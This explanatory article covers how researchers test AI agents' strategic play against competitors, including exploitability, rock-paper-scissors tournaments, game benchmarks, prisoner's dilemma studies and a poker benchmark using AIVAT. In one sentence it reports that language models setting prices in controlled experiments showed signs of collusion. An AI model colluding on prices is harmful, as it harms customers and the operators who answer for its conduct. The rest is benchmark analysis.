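# Testing how AI agents make strategic decisions against competitors

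## What a strategic decision is and why common tests miss it

An AI agent is a language model together with its prompt, its tools, its memory and the program that runs it. It can place an order, answer an offer or set a price. It makes a strategic decision when the result of its choice depends on what other decision-makers choose. Bidding at an auction is a strategic decision because what the bid wins depends on the other bids, but converting the price into euros afterwards is not, because the result doesn't depend on anyone else's choice. Game theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern formalized in 1944, studies strategic decisions, and researchers who test AI agents have taken most of their vocabulary from it. The main questions in their work are whether general-purpose models decide badly against competitors, and whether current tests could detect it if they did.

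Most tasks people give a model, such as adding numbers or finding a bug, have an answer that does not depend on what anyone else does. A problem can also involve other people without being strategic. *The Rules of the Game* (Rasmusen, 2005) gives the example of a city with two newspaper publishers. The publishers are in a game with each other because each knows that its sales depend on both prices, but they are not in a game with their readers, since no single reader thinks about his effect on the publisher.

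The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* uses a river crossing to show how a decision changes when an opponent is also reasoning about it. A traveller must cross by one of three bridges. The first is safe, falling rocks kill one in ten of those who use the second, and cobras kill one in five on the third. With no other dangers, he should take the first. Now suppose he is a fugitive, and a pursuer with a gun picks one bridge and waits at its far end. She will expect him at the safe bridge, so perhaps he should risk the rocks. But she can follow that reasoning too, which makes the cobras look better until he sees that she can also predict that choice. She can work through any argument that singles out one bridge and wait for him there. The rocks and cobras alone don't create this problem because they don't respond to his plans.

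### Rock-paper-scissors

A game has players, actions each player can take, and payoffs, which are numbers that measure how much each player gets from every combination of actions. A strategy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation a player can meet. With a pure strategy, a player always takes the same action in the same situation. With a mixed strategy, the player chooses among actions at random with set probabilities. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. In a general-sum game, both can gain or both can lose, as two shops do in a price war, so who won may be the wrong thing to measure.

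Many games also have imperfect information, meaning that players cannot see everything relevant. In poker, a player cannot tell apart deals that differ only in the opponent's hidden cards, so he has to treat them alike. Mixing is useful in such games because a poker player who bets only on strong cards reveals that his hand is strong whenever he bets. In chess, where both players see the whole board, there is always a best move, and a player loses nothing by making it every time.

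Rock-paper-scissors is about the smallest game with this feature, since each player moves without seeing the other's move. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Suppose an agent plays rock with probability *r*, paper with probability *p* and scissors with probability *s*. An opponent who always plays rock scores *s* − *p* a round on average. Always playing paper scores *r* − *s*, and always playing scissors scores *p* − *r*. These three averages add up to zero, so unless all of them are zero, at least one is positive, and the opponent can come out ahead on average by always playing that action. All three are zero only when the agent plays each action a third of the time.

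The best response to a strategy is the reply that earns the most against it. In rock-paper-scissors, when both players choose uniformly at random, each is playing a best response to the other, so neither can gain by changing strategy alone. A set of strategies with this property, one per player, is called a Nash equilibrium. In two-player zero-sum games, though not in general-sum games, an equilibrium strategy also guarantees its player at least a certain average payoff, whatever the opponent does. This guaranteed payoff is called the value of the game, and in rock-paper-scissors it is zero.

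The probabilities need not be equal. If the fugitive cares only about surviving and the pursuer only about his death, then with the numbers above he takes the safe bridge about 30% of the time, the one with the rocks 33% and the one with the cobras 37%. He uses the worst bridge most often because the pursuer has the least reason to wait there. With this mixture he survives about 60% of the time wherever she waits, and she can prevent him from doing better by mixing correctly herself.

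How far a strategy falls short of the guarantee is its exploitability. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define the shortfall as the value of the game minus what the strategy earns against a best response to it. Writing *v*\* for the value, π for the agent's strategy and σ for the opponent's:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = v^{*} - \min_{\sigma} v(\pi, \sigma)$$

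Here *v*(π, σ) is the agent's average payoff, and the opponent picks the σ that minimizes it. *OpenSpiel* (2019), a paper on a free software library of games, averages the figure over both seats when they differ, as they do in poker.

An agent that plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each breaks even on average against a uniform opponent. Against one who always plays paper, it loses half the rounds, wins a quarter and ties the rest, for an average loss of 0.25 a round. No opponent can do better than that, so the agent's exploitability is 0.25. Uniform play has an exploitability of zero, but it only breaks even on average, even against a player who always chooses rock.

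### Three meanings of playing well

The table gives the average payoff per round for five strategies against three kinds of opponent.

| Agent's strategy | Against uniform play | Against its worst opponent | Against "always rock" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half rock, a quarter each paper and scissors | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Always rock | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Two thirds paper, one third rock | 0 | −0.33 | +0.67 |
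| Always paper | 0 | −1 | +1 |

Each column corresponds to something people mean when they say that an agent plays well, and the columns disagree.

The first is the result against an equilibrium player, which is zero in every row. Rock-paper-scissors is an extreme case. In richer games, some actions are blunders, such as folding an unbeatable hand, and an equilibrium player profits from them. But an agent that uses only sensible actions, in the wrong proportions, loses nothing against a fixed equilibrium opponent. A draw with such an opponent therefore rules out blunders but doesn't show whether the agent is predictable.

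Predictability shows up in the second column, the result against the worst opponent the agent could meet. The difference can be large. Timbers and colleagues used a common learning algorithm to train an agent at Leduc poker, a miniature version of the game. It lost 0.72 a game to a near-equilibrium program. Against its worst opponent, an exact best response, it would have lost 2.39, averaged over the two seats. A player choosing its actions at random would have lost 2.37, so by this measure the training had not improved the agent.

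Exploitability is hard to compute in large games. An exact calculation has to go through the whole game, and two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has around 10^160 decision points, so researchers have to settle for estimates. In games that end in a win or a loss, exploitability can also fail to separate strong programs from weak ones. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play gets the same score as a program that always resigns, because both are as exploitable as possible. Exploitability also measures how an agent does against the opponent best able to beat it, and the agent may never meet that opponent.

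The agent also has to infer how the opponents it actually meets play and adjust to them, which is called opponent modelling. If an opponent always plays rock, for example, the agent has to learn by watching that it should play paper. Adjusting is risky because every departure from uniform play that gains against one opponent loses against another. The size of the possible loss relative to the gain varies. The agent in the fourth row wins two thirds of a point per round against the rock player and risks losing one third against a different opponent. Always playing paper would add one third to the gain and two thirds to the possible loss. How far the agent should depart from uniform play depends on how sure it is about its opponent and whether the opponent may be setting a trap.

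*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz et al., 2023) argues that neither average winnings nor robustness against a "nemesis" is generally enough alone, and it presents a test that reports both. The opponents are 43 programs from two competitions that Darse Billings ran in the early 2000s. Some are deliberately foolish, like one that plays the digits of pi, and others are very cunning. Each player faces them in matches of 1,000 rounds. The test records the player's average winnings per match against all the programs, and the most that any one program won from it.

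"Always rock" lost an average of 610 points a match, and lost all 1,000 to the program that exploited it most. Uniform random play averaged zero. Its worst average against any opponent was a loss of about 9, which in theory should also be zero; the difference comes from picking the largest of many noisy averages. Greenberg, the program that won the second competition, gained an average of 288 points a match and never lost more than 4 on average to any opponent. Uniform random play, the equilibrium strategy, was therefore safe but finished far behind Greenberg, which predicted its opponents' moves and was hard to predict.

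One entrant in this test was Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no training on the game. The researchers gave it the history of the match, had it predict the opponent's next move, and used their own code to play whatever beats that move. It gained 201 points a match and lost 46 to its worst opponent. Only three of the 43 programs did better on winnings minus worst loss. This is a good result for opponent modelling by a model that is now old, although the model only made the predictions and the researchers' code chose the moves.

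Results of this third kind hold only for the set of opponents used in the test. When Lanctot and colleagues trained learning programs specifically to beat each of the 43, the average worst loss rose from 316 to 420, so testing against the original opponents had left a good part of the weakness undetected. A different set of opponents can also produce a different ranking, because strategies can beat one another in a circle, as rock, paper and scissors do.

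### A gap in ability or a gap in measurement

Specialized programs can play strategic games well. Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four top professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em in January 2017, and Pluribus beat professionals at the six-player game in 2019. In 2022 Meta's Cicero reached human level in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and break them. The makers of each program knew the game in advance and built the program around it, and Libratus took more than 15 million core-hours of computation. A general-purpose model gets the rules in its prompt and has to start playing, so the success of these programs is little evidence that it can play well.

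The question has some practical importance because agents are starting to do work in which they negotiate or compete with others. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) lists experiments in which language models ran a small commercial operation, traded in simulated marketplaces and set prices. The pricing experiments showed signs of collusion. These were all controlled experiments, but a buying agent that haggles with a selling agent is making strategic decisions whether or not anyone has tested it in that role.

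A test of how an agent decides against a competitor has to include a competitor, and most evaluations don't. *Beyond Scaling* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes them as giving the model a fixed input and scoring its answer in isolation. A standard set of 8,500 grade-school mathematics problems works this way, as do the usual tests of general knowledge and programming. Harder questions would not help, and neither would questions about game theory. "What is the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors?" also has a fixed answer, and a model can get it right and still play rock too often.

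People who call strategic decisions a weak point of AI may mean that models play badly against competitors (a capability gap) or that existing tests cannot show whether they do (a measurement gap). Someone can believe in one gap and doubt the other, and the evidence for the two differs in quality.

There is a fair amount of older evidence for the capability gap. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reviews the experiments and concludes that models cooperate readily but coordinate poorly, and that neither using larger models nor prompting them to reason in the standard ways reliably helps. In one benchmark it cites, every model trailed humans by at least 11%. However, most of the models in these studies are from the generation of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3, with OpenAI's o1-preview among the newest, and the experimenters typically gave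 them a bare script without tools or an added reasoning procedure. Failing to coordinate with a partner is also a different fault from losing to a rival.

Li and colleagues tested rivalry directly, in a two-player war game where each side sees only part of the map. They report that models that excel at isolated reasoning do not always win, but the problem was speed. Models built for reasoning dominated when they could think as long as they liked. They fell behind in the real-time version because they took too long to answer and quicker models moved first.

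The most recent evidence suggests otherwise. Shadarevian and colleagues had twelve models play two-player betting games generated by a program, so that no model could know them beforehand. The researchers computed exact equilibria for 27 of the games. Against equilibrium play in those games, the frontier models achieved the equilibrium value, while weaker models lost. After this result, it is hard to argue that the best models are simply bad at strategic games. Still, the result belongs in the first column of the table. Like the half-rock player, an agent can match the equilibrium value against equilibrium play and still be easy to exploit. Each match was also a single deal, with no memory of earlier ones, so a model had almost no chance to learn an opponent's habits.

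The case for a measurement gap is stronger, and it comes from the people who build the tests. *MINDGAMES* (2026), which reports on a competition among 944 agents, objects that existing evaluations use static vignettes or single games, while real settings call for several kinds of reasoning over a long interaction. *Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) similarly criticizes benchmarks that test bidding, bluffing and bargaining separately, when a trader needs to combine them. People who build new benchmarks have an interest in finding fault with old ones, so these criticisms should carry slightly less weight. But the objections that Shadarevian and colleagues raise against fixed sets of games can be checked case by case. Strong models may all reach the top of the scale, so the test no longer separates them. Well-known games are often in the training data, so a model may be recalling someone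 else's solution. And a good score at one familiar game does not show how the same model will do when the rules or the opponents change.

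## Tests built from classic games

A simple way to give a model a competitor is to have it play a well-understood game. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this in *GTBENCH* with ten games and models of the GPT-4 generation. The scores are now out of date, but researchers still build on the design.

| Game | What the player does | Can players see everything relevant? | Is there chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
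| Tic-tac-toe | Completes a line of three | Yes | No |
| Connect Four | Drops discs to line up four | Yes | No |
| Breakthrough | Advances pieces to the far side of a board | Yes | No |
| Nim | Takes objects from piles, trying not to take the last | Yes | No |
| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | Cooperates or betrays, round after round | Yes | No |
| Pig | Rolls a die and decides when to stop and keep the points | Yes | Yes |
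| Kuhn poker | Bets on one card from a deck of three | No | Yes |
| Liar's dice | Bids on dice that are partly hidden, or calls a bluff | No | Yes |
| Blind auction | Bids without seeing the rival's bid | No | Yes |
| Negotiation | Proposes ways to divide a set of items | No | Yes |

The classification also labels the blind auction and the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time, as dynamic, and turn-based games such as tic-tac-toe as static.

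Each model met three sorts of opponent. One chose its moves at random, as a check that the model could play at all. Another was another language model. The hardest was a conventional program, usually Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out possible moves by simulating how the game might continue and prefers the moves that tend to end well. It ran 1,000 simulations. In the prisoner's dilemma, the program was tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Each pairing played 50 matches, with each side going first in half of them. The score compares the points of the model, *S*, with those of its opponent, *S*′:

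$$\text{relative advantage} = \frac{S - S'}{S + S'}$$

In a zero-sum game, a win earns one point and a draw half a point. The score runs from −1, if the model lost every match, to 1, if it won every match.

All the models easily beat random play. Against tree search, they scored −1 in the first four games of the table, whatever style of reasoning they were prompted to use. That is a very poor result, since any careful player can force a draw at tic-tac-toe. In most of the games with chance, the models scored around zero against tree search. Liar's dice was an exception, which Duan and colleagues attribute to the small role of chance in the two-player version.

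These results may not show that models could handle uncertainty but not pure calculation, because a score near zero is easier to get in some games than in others. In Kuhn poker, each player puts in one chip, receives one of the three cards, and may bet one more chip. A player who always bets and never folds holds the higher card half the time and wins all those hands, so it wins at least half of its hands against any opponent. The published scoring rule counts wins, not chips, so this player cannot average below zero. Yet an opponent who folds the lowest card and calls with the other two takes a third of a chip per hand from it on average. GPT-4 came out ahead of tree search at Kuhn poker, but its score does not show that it bet well.

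The losses at board games are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a model can lose by misreading the board. Duan and colleagues reviewed 157 of GPT-4's turns by hand. The most common fault, at 45%, was a reasonable plan followed by a move that did not carry it out. The next, at 33%, was failing to see an immediate win or loss. Both are failures to read the board. A model that cannot tell which squares are empty will lose to any competent opponent, whether or not it can anticipate that opponent's moves.

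In a direct successor to this test two years later, *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 on three of the same games. At Nim, all three now played perfectly against a perfect opponent. At tic-tac-toe, they drew 91 to 100 games out of 100. At Connect Four, they beat random play every time but lost all 30 games to a tree search with 5,000 simulations, after making about ten moves per game on average. So part of the 2024 finding still held for these models, though each played only ten games against the tree search, which is a small sample, and newer models have since replaced them.

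### Measuring how far a model thinks ahead

Winning or losing doesn't show how a model reached its choice. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, tried to measure how many steps a model takes in reasoning about the other player. They object to judging a model only by whether it plays the equilibrium, because equilibrium assumes perfectly rational players and doesn't show what went wrong when a model departs from it.

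The slides for *Competing Large Language Models in Multi-Agent Gaming Environments* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) use a guessing game to illustrate a step of reasoning. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. Random guesses average 50, so a player who thinks one step ahead picks 33. A player who thinks two steps ahead expects others to pick 33 and picks 22. A third step leads to 15, and further steps lead down to zero, the equilibrium.

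Jia and colleagues applied this idea to 22 models and 13 small games in which a table gives the payoffs. They had each model choose 30 times in each game and counted its choices. They then looked for the depth of reasoning that would make those counts most likely. In their formula, a player at level 0 chooses at random. A player at level *k* expects opponents to be a mixture of the lower levels, and leans towards whatever pays best against that mixture. The probability of choosing action *a* is

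$$p(a) = \sum_{k \ge 0} \frac{\tau^{k} e^{-\tau}}{k!} \cdot \frac{e^{\gamma k U_k(a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\gamma k U_k(b)}}$$

The first factor is the share of players at level *k*, and the second is the chance that such a player picks *a*. *U*ₖ(*a*) is the payoff the player expects from *a*. The number γ measures how consistently players pick the better option, and τ, the average level, is the model's depth of reasoning.

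The top models were OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, but none reasoned deeply in every game. o1 had a reasoning depth of 4.7 in the basic competitive game but only 0.1 in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, while DeepSeek-R1 reached 3.6 in the basic cooperation game but less than 0.1 in the competitive one. The smallest Llama model sometimes scored higher than one fifty times its size. Longer reasoning was not associated with better choices. The leaders in the competitive and cooperative games wrote their shortest reasoning in the games they were best at, and long traces often consisted of repeated self-doubt.

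τ may not measure what its name suggests. In its written reasoning, o1 nearly always compared the worst outcome of each option. A player can do that without predicting what the opponent will do, and still get a high τ.

Depth scores are harder to interpret in the cooperation game. Two players who both take the risky option get 8 each, and two who both play safe get 5. If only one takes the risk, that player gets nothing and the other gets 7. Against random play, the risky option is worth 4 on average and the safe one 6, so a level-1 player plays safe. Higher-level players expect even more caution and also play safe. Under the published formula, a model that always took the risk would therefore get a depth near zero, although both players taking the risk is an equilibrium and the best result for both. This fits badly with the suggestion of Jia and colleagues that DeepSeek-R1 did well in cooperative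 games because its training favours mutual benefit. The same models' depth scores also changed when the prompt gave them a different sex or sexual orientation, with the payoffs unchanged. The scores describe choices under one prompt, and "depth" is one interpretation of them.

### Choosing at random

Neither approach shows whether a model can make itself unpredictable. To do this, a model has to recognize that it should randomize its actions and then do so. Language models are poor at producing random sequences, so when one plays rock-paper-scissors predictably, the test may not show which step failed.

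*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) separated the two with a game based on the Chinese story of Tian Ji's horse race. Each player has seven horses, with speeds from 1 to 7. In each round, both players send out an unused horse, and the faster horse earns its player a point. If the opponent picks at random from the remaining horses, each of the player's horses meets a random rival, so no order is better than another. It is therefore an equilibrium for both players to choose at random. In each round, the program drew a horse at random and offered it to the model, which could use it or ignore it.

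Five models played ten tournaments against each other and against themselves, under three prompts. The first included the old story and encouraged clever tactics, the second gave only the rules, and the third stated that choosing at random was the equilibrium. The two weaker models, Doubao 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini, rarely chose the random horse under any prompt, and Doubao kept racing its fastest horses early. The stronger models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the random horse much more often when the prompt stated the equilibrium and they faced each other. Against weak models, they stopped randomizing and rightly exploited their opponents' patterns.

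The models had read that they should take the random horse, so doing so mostly shows that they followed advice and is modest evidence that they knew when to randomize. Yang also measured randomness by how often a model followed the program's suggestion, so a model that randomized well by its own method would have looked as if it were not randomizing at all.

Later work suggests that producing the mixture is the easier problem to fix. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) prompts the model to write a random string and derive its move from that string. With this prompt, a model's score averaged close to zero in 100-game matches of rock-paper-scissors against programs designed to find patterns, even though only the programs had access to the match history.

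Choosing the right mixture of moves is harder than carrying it out. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) used matching pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. If the first player's prize for matching on heads goes up, her equilibrium mixture stays the same, even though the larger prize seems like a reason to show heads more often. Her mixture has to keep her opponent indifferent between heads and tails, and his payoffs haven't changed, so only his mixture should change. Giving models an external randomizer largely solved the problem of carrying out a mixture, but some declined to use it as their own prize rose. People make the same mistake. An informed opponent needs relatively few observations to profit from it, and could then use what it learned against other agents that run on the same model.

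### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who both cooperate get 3 points each, and two who both defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting scores more in a single round whatever the other player does, but over many rounds a player can punish a defector, so cooperating may earn more points. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs to play the game in a tournament, and tit-for-tat did famously well.

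In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) entered language models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament against 240 strategies that researchers have collected. Matches either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. The models did at least as well as the best classical strategies. They tended to cooperate first and to retaliate when an opponent defected.

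In a second experiment, the opponent changed strategy partway through. The best model took 3.7 rounds to recover, and ten human participants took 5.4. This is the most direct measurement of how fast models detect a changed opponent, but it should be treated with caution because the paper is inconsistent. According to the abstract and results, the model adapted faster than people, but according to the introduction, it adapted more slowly. The paper also doesn't name the models. Against an unchanging opponent, the model reportedly cooperated 81% of the time and earned 4.25. If that is an average per round, it is impossible under the stated rules, because a player who cooperates that often can earn at most 3.37.

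The general idea that models can anticipate a predictable opponent has better support. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), researchers at Google had people and models play repeated rock-paper-scissors against 15 programs with patterns a player could learn and exploit. They attribute the frontier models' better performance to a more sophisticated understanding of the opponent. Google makes one of the model families in the study, but the result agrees with Chinchilla's strong performance against the 43 rock-paper-scissors programs.

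A player may also need to adapt to how long the game will last. Let δ be the probability that another round follows. Against an opponent who never forgives a defection, cooperating throughout earns 3/(1 − δ) on average, while defecting throughout earns 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is therefore at least as good when δ is one half or more. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) varied this probability in tournaments where successful strategies multiplied and unsuccessful ones died out.

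| Chance that the match ends after each round | δ | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini switched to defection when δ fell below one half. GPT-4o mini cooperated even more than before, and its copies died out by the third of five phases. Each tournament ran only once and both models are small and old, so the table can't be used to rank today's companies. But it shows that two models that behave similarly under one set of conditions can behave differently under another. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which also used fixed opponents such as tit-for-tat, states a similar pattern in its title.

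Adapting within a match is also different from getting better at a game over many matches. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (Guo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 people with four agent designs that store lessons from past games. They played a version of Connect Four, a small Othello board and a puzzle about trapping a cat. Each person played at least 11 games, and people steadily made fewer moves that look good at first but turn out badly. In the Connect Four version, the choices of all 12 participants became closer to those of a strong solver. The agents played 128 games, and their gains were erratic and often disappeared. The agents stored sensible principles, such as checking for threats, but then miscalculated where a disc would land.

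### Known answers and easy games

Classic games are attractive as tests because a researcher can compute the right answer and doesn't need a person or another model to judge the play, but the computation can still be wrong. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) rechecked their own earlier benchmark against the raw transcripts. A limit of 1,024 tokens (pieces of words) had cut off some models before they gave an answer, and the software had silently filled in a fixed move. They had also set the equilibrium target for bluffing at 34%, when the correct figure for the hands in question was two thirds. Rewording the prompt raised GPT-4o mini's bluffing rate from 8% to about 65%, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59%. GTBench had the same token limit, though its agents completed at least 90% of their games.

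The more common objection is contamination, meaning that well-known games appear in the training data. Rada and Lisý disguised tic-tac-toe to test whether models rely on remembered play. In one version, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is equivalent to tic-tac-toe because the numbers fit into a three-by-three square in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. Other versions add 5 to every number or turn the game into a story about crossing a river.

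Most models played about as well when the game was disguised, and the study concludes that faulty memory does not explain their mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite made the best move 99% of the time with the shifted numbers, although it named tic-tac-toe in only a quarter of its reasoning summaries. The evidence is mixed, however. The same model fell to 70% on the river story, and Qwen 3.5 fell from 95% to 72%. Gemini 3.1 Pro played perfectly in every version, but it also recognized the game in at least 83% of its summaries, so the disguise doesn't rule out that it used a remembered strategy.

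Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that varying the length of the game makes memorized answers less useful. The benefit is limited, because a model can also memorize the textbook rule that cooperation needs a long future. Huang and colleagues propose a similar change to the guessing game, replacing two thirds with other fractions. Shadarevian and colleagues address the problem more thoroughly by generating new games for every test.

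Models also master small games quickly. In Rada and Lisý's version of Nim, the player who moves second can always win, so a model that moves second in half of 100 games can win at most 50 against a perfect opponent. All three frontier models won 50. Against the fallible tree search, GPT-5.4 won 86 games, GLM-5.2 won 94 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won all 100. A perfect opponent would have won half of those games from the starting position, so the scores differed at least partly because some models exploited mistakes better than others. A small game can therefore still distinguish between models when a weaker opponent replaces the perfect one.

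Duan and colleagues argue that a bare board game shows whether a model can reason, while games with elaborate stories and a lot of talk let it get by on fluent language. Simple games also let researchers change one thing at a time. Yang, for example, could supply the randomness and study only the decision to use it, which would be very difficult in a business negotiation. But a model may fail a simple game for a reason unrelated to competitors, such as misreading the board. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) looks for the cause of failure inside the model by decoding its beliefs about its opponent and comparing them with its actions.

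## Poker against a near-perfect program

Like Kuhn poker, two-player no-limit Texas hold'em involves hidden cards and bluffing, but it is far too large to solve exactly. Specialized programs do play it close to equilibrium, so researchers can use one as a fixed opponent for language models.

Each player receives two private cards. One player must bet a small blind and the other a big blind, which is twice as large, and they swap roles every hand. After a first round of betting, the dealer turns up three shared cards, then a fourth and then a fifth, with more betting each time. A player who faces a bet can fold (give up the hand), call (match the bet) or raise. "No-limit" means that a player can bet any amount up to all of their chips. If nobody folds, the best five-card hand made from the private and shared cards wins the pot. Players measure results in big blinds won or lost per hundred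 hands (bb/100), and a strong professional wins about 5.

In March 2026, *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tested language models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.4 against a poker program made by GTO Wizard, a company that sells tools for studying poker. (GTO stands for "game theory optimal", the poker term for equilibrium play.) The program learned by playing hundreds of millions of hands against itself, and it works out its strategy during play. In 2022 it beat Slumbot, the winner of the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 19.4 bb/100 over 150,000 hands. The paper describes the program's exploitability as close to zero but gives no figure, so the main evidence that it is near-perfect is the Slumbot match and the method it uses.

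Each model played 5,000 hands, and both players started every hand with 200 big blinds. The prompt listed the cards, chips and betting history as text and described the opponent as a solver approximating a Nash equilibrium. The model had to return an action and a sentence or two of reasoning. It had no calculator or other tools and no memory of earlier hands, so the test comes close to measuring the model's unaided ability.

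### Removing luck from the score

Luck can hide even large differences in skill in poker tests. In 2015, four professionals played 80,000 hands against a program called Claudico and won by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, which professionals consider a huge margin. The result was still on the edge of statistical significance.

The benchmark deals with this by using a method from Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*. The method starts with a rough estimate, *u*, of how much a player can expect to win after each possible event. Whenever chance decides something, such as the next card, it adds a correction to the player's result:

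$$\text{correction} = \sum_{a} p(a)\,u(a) - u(o)$$

Here *p*(*a*) is the probability of outcome *a*, and *o* is the outcome that occurred. Suppose a player has one chance in five of getting the last card he needs. His estimated result is a win of 40 big blinds if the card comes and a loss of 10 if it doesn't, which averages zero. The method subtracts 40 from his result if the card comes and adds 10 if it doesn't. These corrections also average zero, because 0.2 × (−40) + 0.8 × 10 = 0, so they remove luck without favouring either side.

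Bad estimates leave more luck in the score, but they don't bias it. If *u* had been 100 and 0, the corrections would have been −80 and +20, which again average zero.

Players also create luck by choosing at random. If the program bluffs one time in three, the bluff may come at a good or a bad moment for its opponent. AIVAT can correct for these choices too if the player's probabilities are known. GTO Wizard has the probabilities for its own program but not for the language model, so it corrects only for the program's choices. It also averages the result over all the cards the program could have held, given how it bet, instead of using the cards it actually held. This is fair because the model could not see those cards and would have acted the same way whichever they were.

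GPT-5.4, for example, finished its 5,000 hands 29.1 bb/100 ahead in actual chips. Averaging over the program's possible cards reduces that to 5.5. Subtracting 9.6 for GPT-5.4's luck with the cards and 13.8 for its luck with the program's choices leaves a loss of 17.8.

In Burch and colleagues' tests of no-limit hold'em, AIVAT cut the standard deviation of a hand's result from 26.3 chips to 8.3. The number of hands needed for a given precision grows with the square of the standard deviation, and (26.3 / 8.3)² is about 10, which is why AIVAT is said to need a tenth of the hands. The saving may be larger against GTO Wizard's program. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) compared raw and corrected results for 15 agent set-ups over 71,439 hands against that program and found that the correction reduced the variance by a median factor of 54.

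The guarantee against bias holds only if the estimates are fixed before anyone sees the hands. Kim and Sandholm (2026) deliberately broke this rule in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, using 10,000 hands from the Pluribus experiment. When they tuned the estimates to make the corrected results vary as little as possible, all 14 players appeared to win more than 200 bb/100, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. By tuning for a different target, they could make the same player a statistically significant winner or loser. There is no sign that GTO Wizard did anything like this, but its program is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check the estimates.

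### Scores beside simple baselines

Provost and colleagues also entered players that follow a trivial rule, which makes the scores easier to interpret. The table gives selected scores in bb/100, taken from their detailed results because their summary table mixes standard errors with 95% intervals.

| Player | Score after AIVAT | Standard error | Actual chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −16.0 | 3.0 | −26.3 |
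| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | −17.8 | 3.7 | +29.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 4.4 | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | 2.3 | −30.4 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −57.5 | 6.9 | −54.9 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 | 7.7 | −85.7 |
| *Always fold* | −64.6 | 1.7 | −63.1 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 13.1 | −173.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −189.7 | 15.3 | −190.2 |
| *Always check or call* | −241.0 | 13.4 | −269.3 |
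| *Random actions* | −284.9 | 15.1 | −301.7 |
| *Always bet everything* | −380.6 | 2.2 | −332.4 |

A player who folds every hand loses half a big blind in one seat and at most one in the other, so always folding loses at most 75 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-4 lost 136, much more than this limit. Grok 4 and GPT-5.4 without reasoning did no better than always folding, once the margin of error is taken into account. Turning reasoning on cut GPT-5.4's loss by more than two thirds.

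The best score improved from −136 to −16 in less than three years, but −16 is still a heavy loss, about three times the size of what a strong professional expects to win. Zero is roughly the best possible score, because the players swap seats and a perfect player would only break even against an equilibrium opponent. GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard* advertises that no model has won, though a model could only win on the luck-adjusted score if the program had weaknesses.

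The order of the top models means little. GPT-5.3 finished 1.8 bb/100 ahead of GPT-5.4, but the standard error of that difference is about 4.8. GPT-5.3's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro, nearly 15 bb/100, is much too large to be explained by chance.

### Misread cards and predictable bets

Some of the losses come from misreading the cards. GPT-4 once reported five of a kind on a board of 2, 6, 5, 5, 5. Gemini 3 Pro reasoned as if there were two queens on the board when there was one. GPT-5.3 made a smaller mistake in about 2% of hands, mostly by treating two cards of different suits as if they matched, and the mistake usually persisted to the end of the hand. Matching suits make a hand stronger because they can lead to a flush, which is five cards of one suit.

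The format of the prompt may contribute to this mistake. The benchmark writes the queen of diamonds and the nine of spades as "Qd9s", but in poker shorthand "Q9s" means a queen and a nine of the *same* suit. In all five examples of the mistake that Provost and colleagues print, from GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5, the second card is a spade, so the code ends in "s". Five examples don't prove that the format is a cause, but an experimenter could easily test this by writing "nine of spades" instead. Provost and colleagues think that misreading explains some of the gap but not all of it, and they don't estimate how much.

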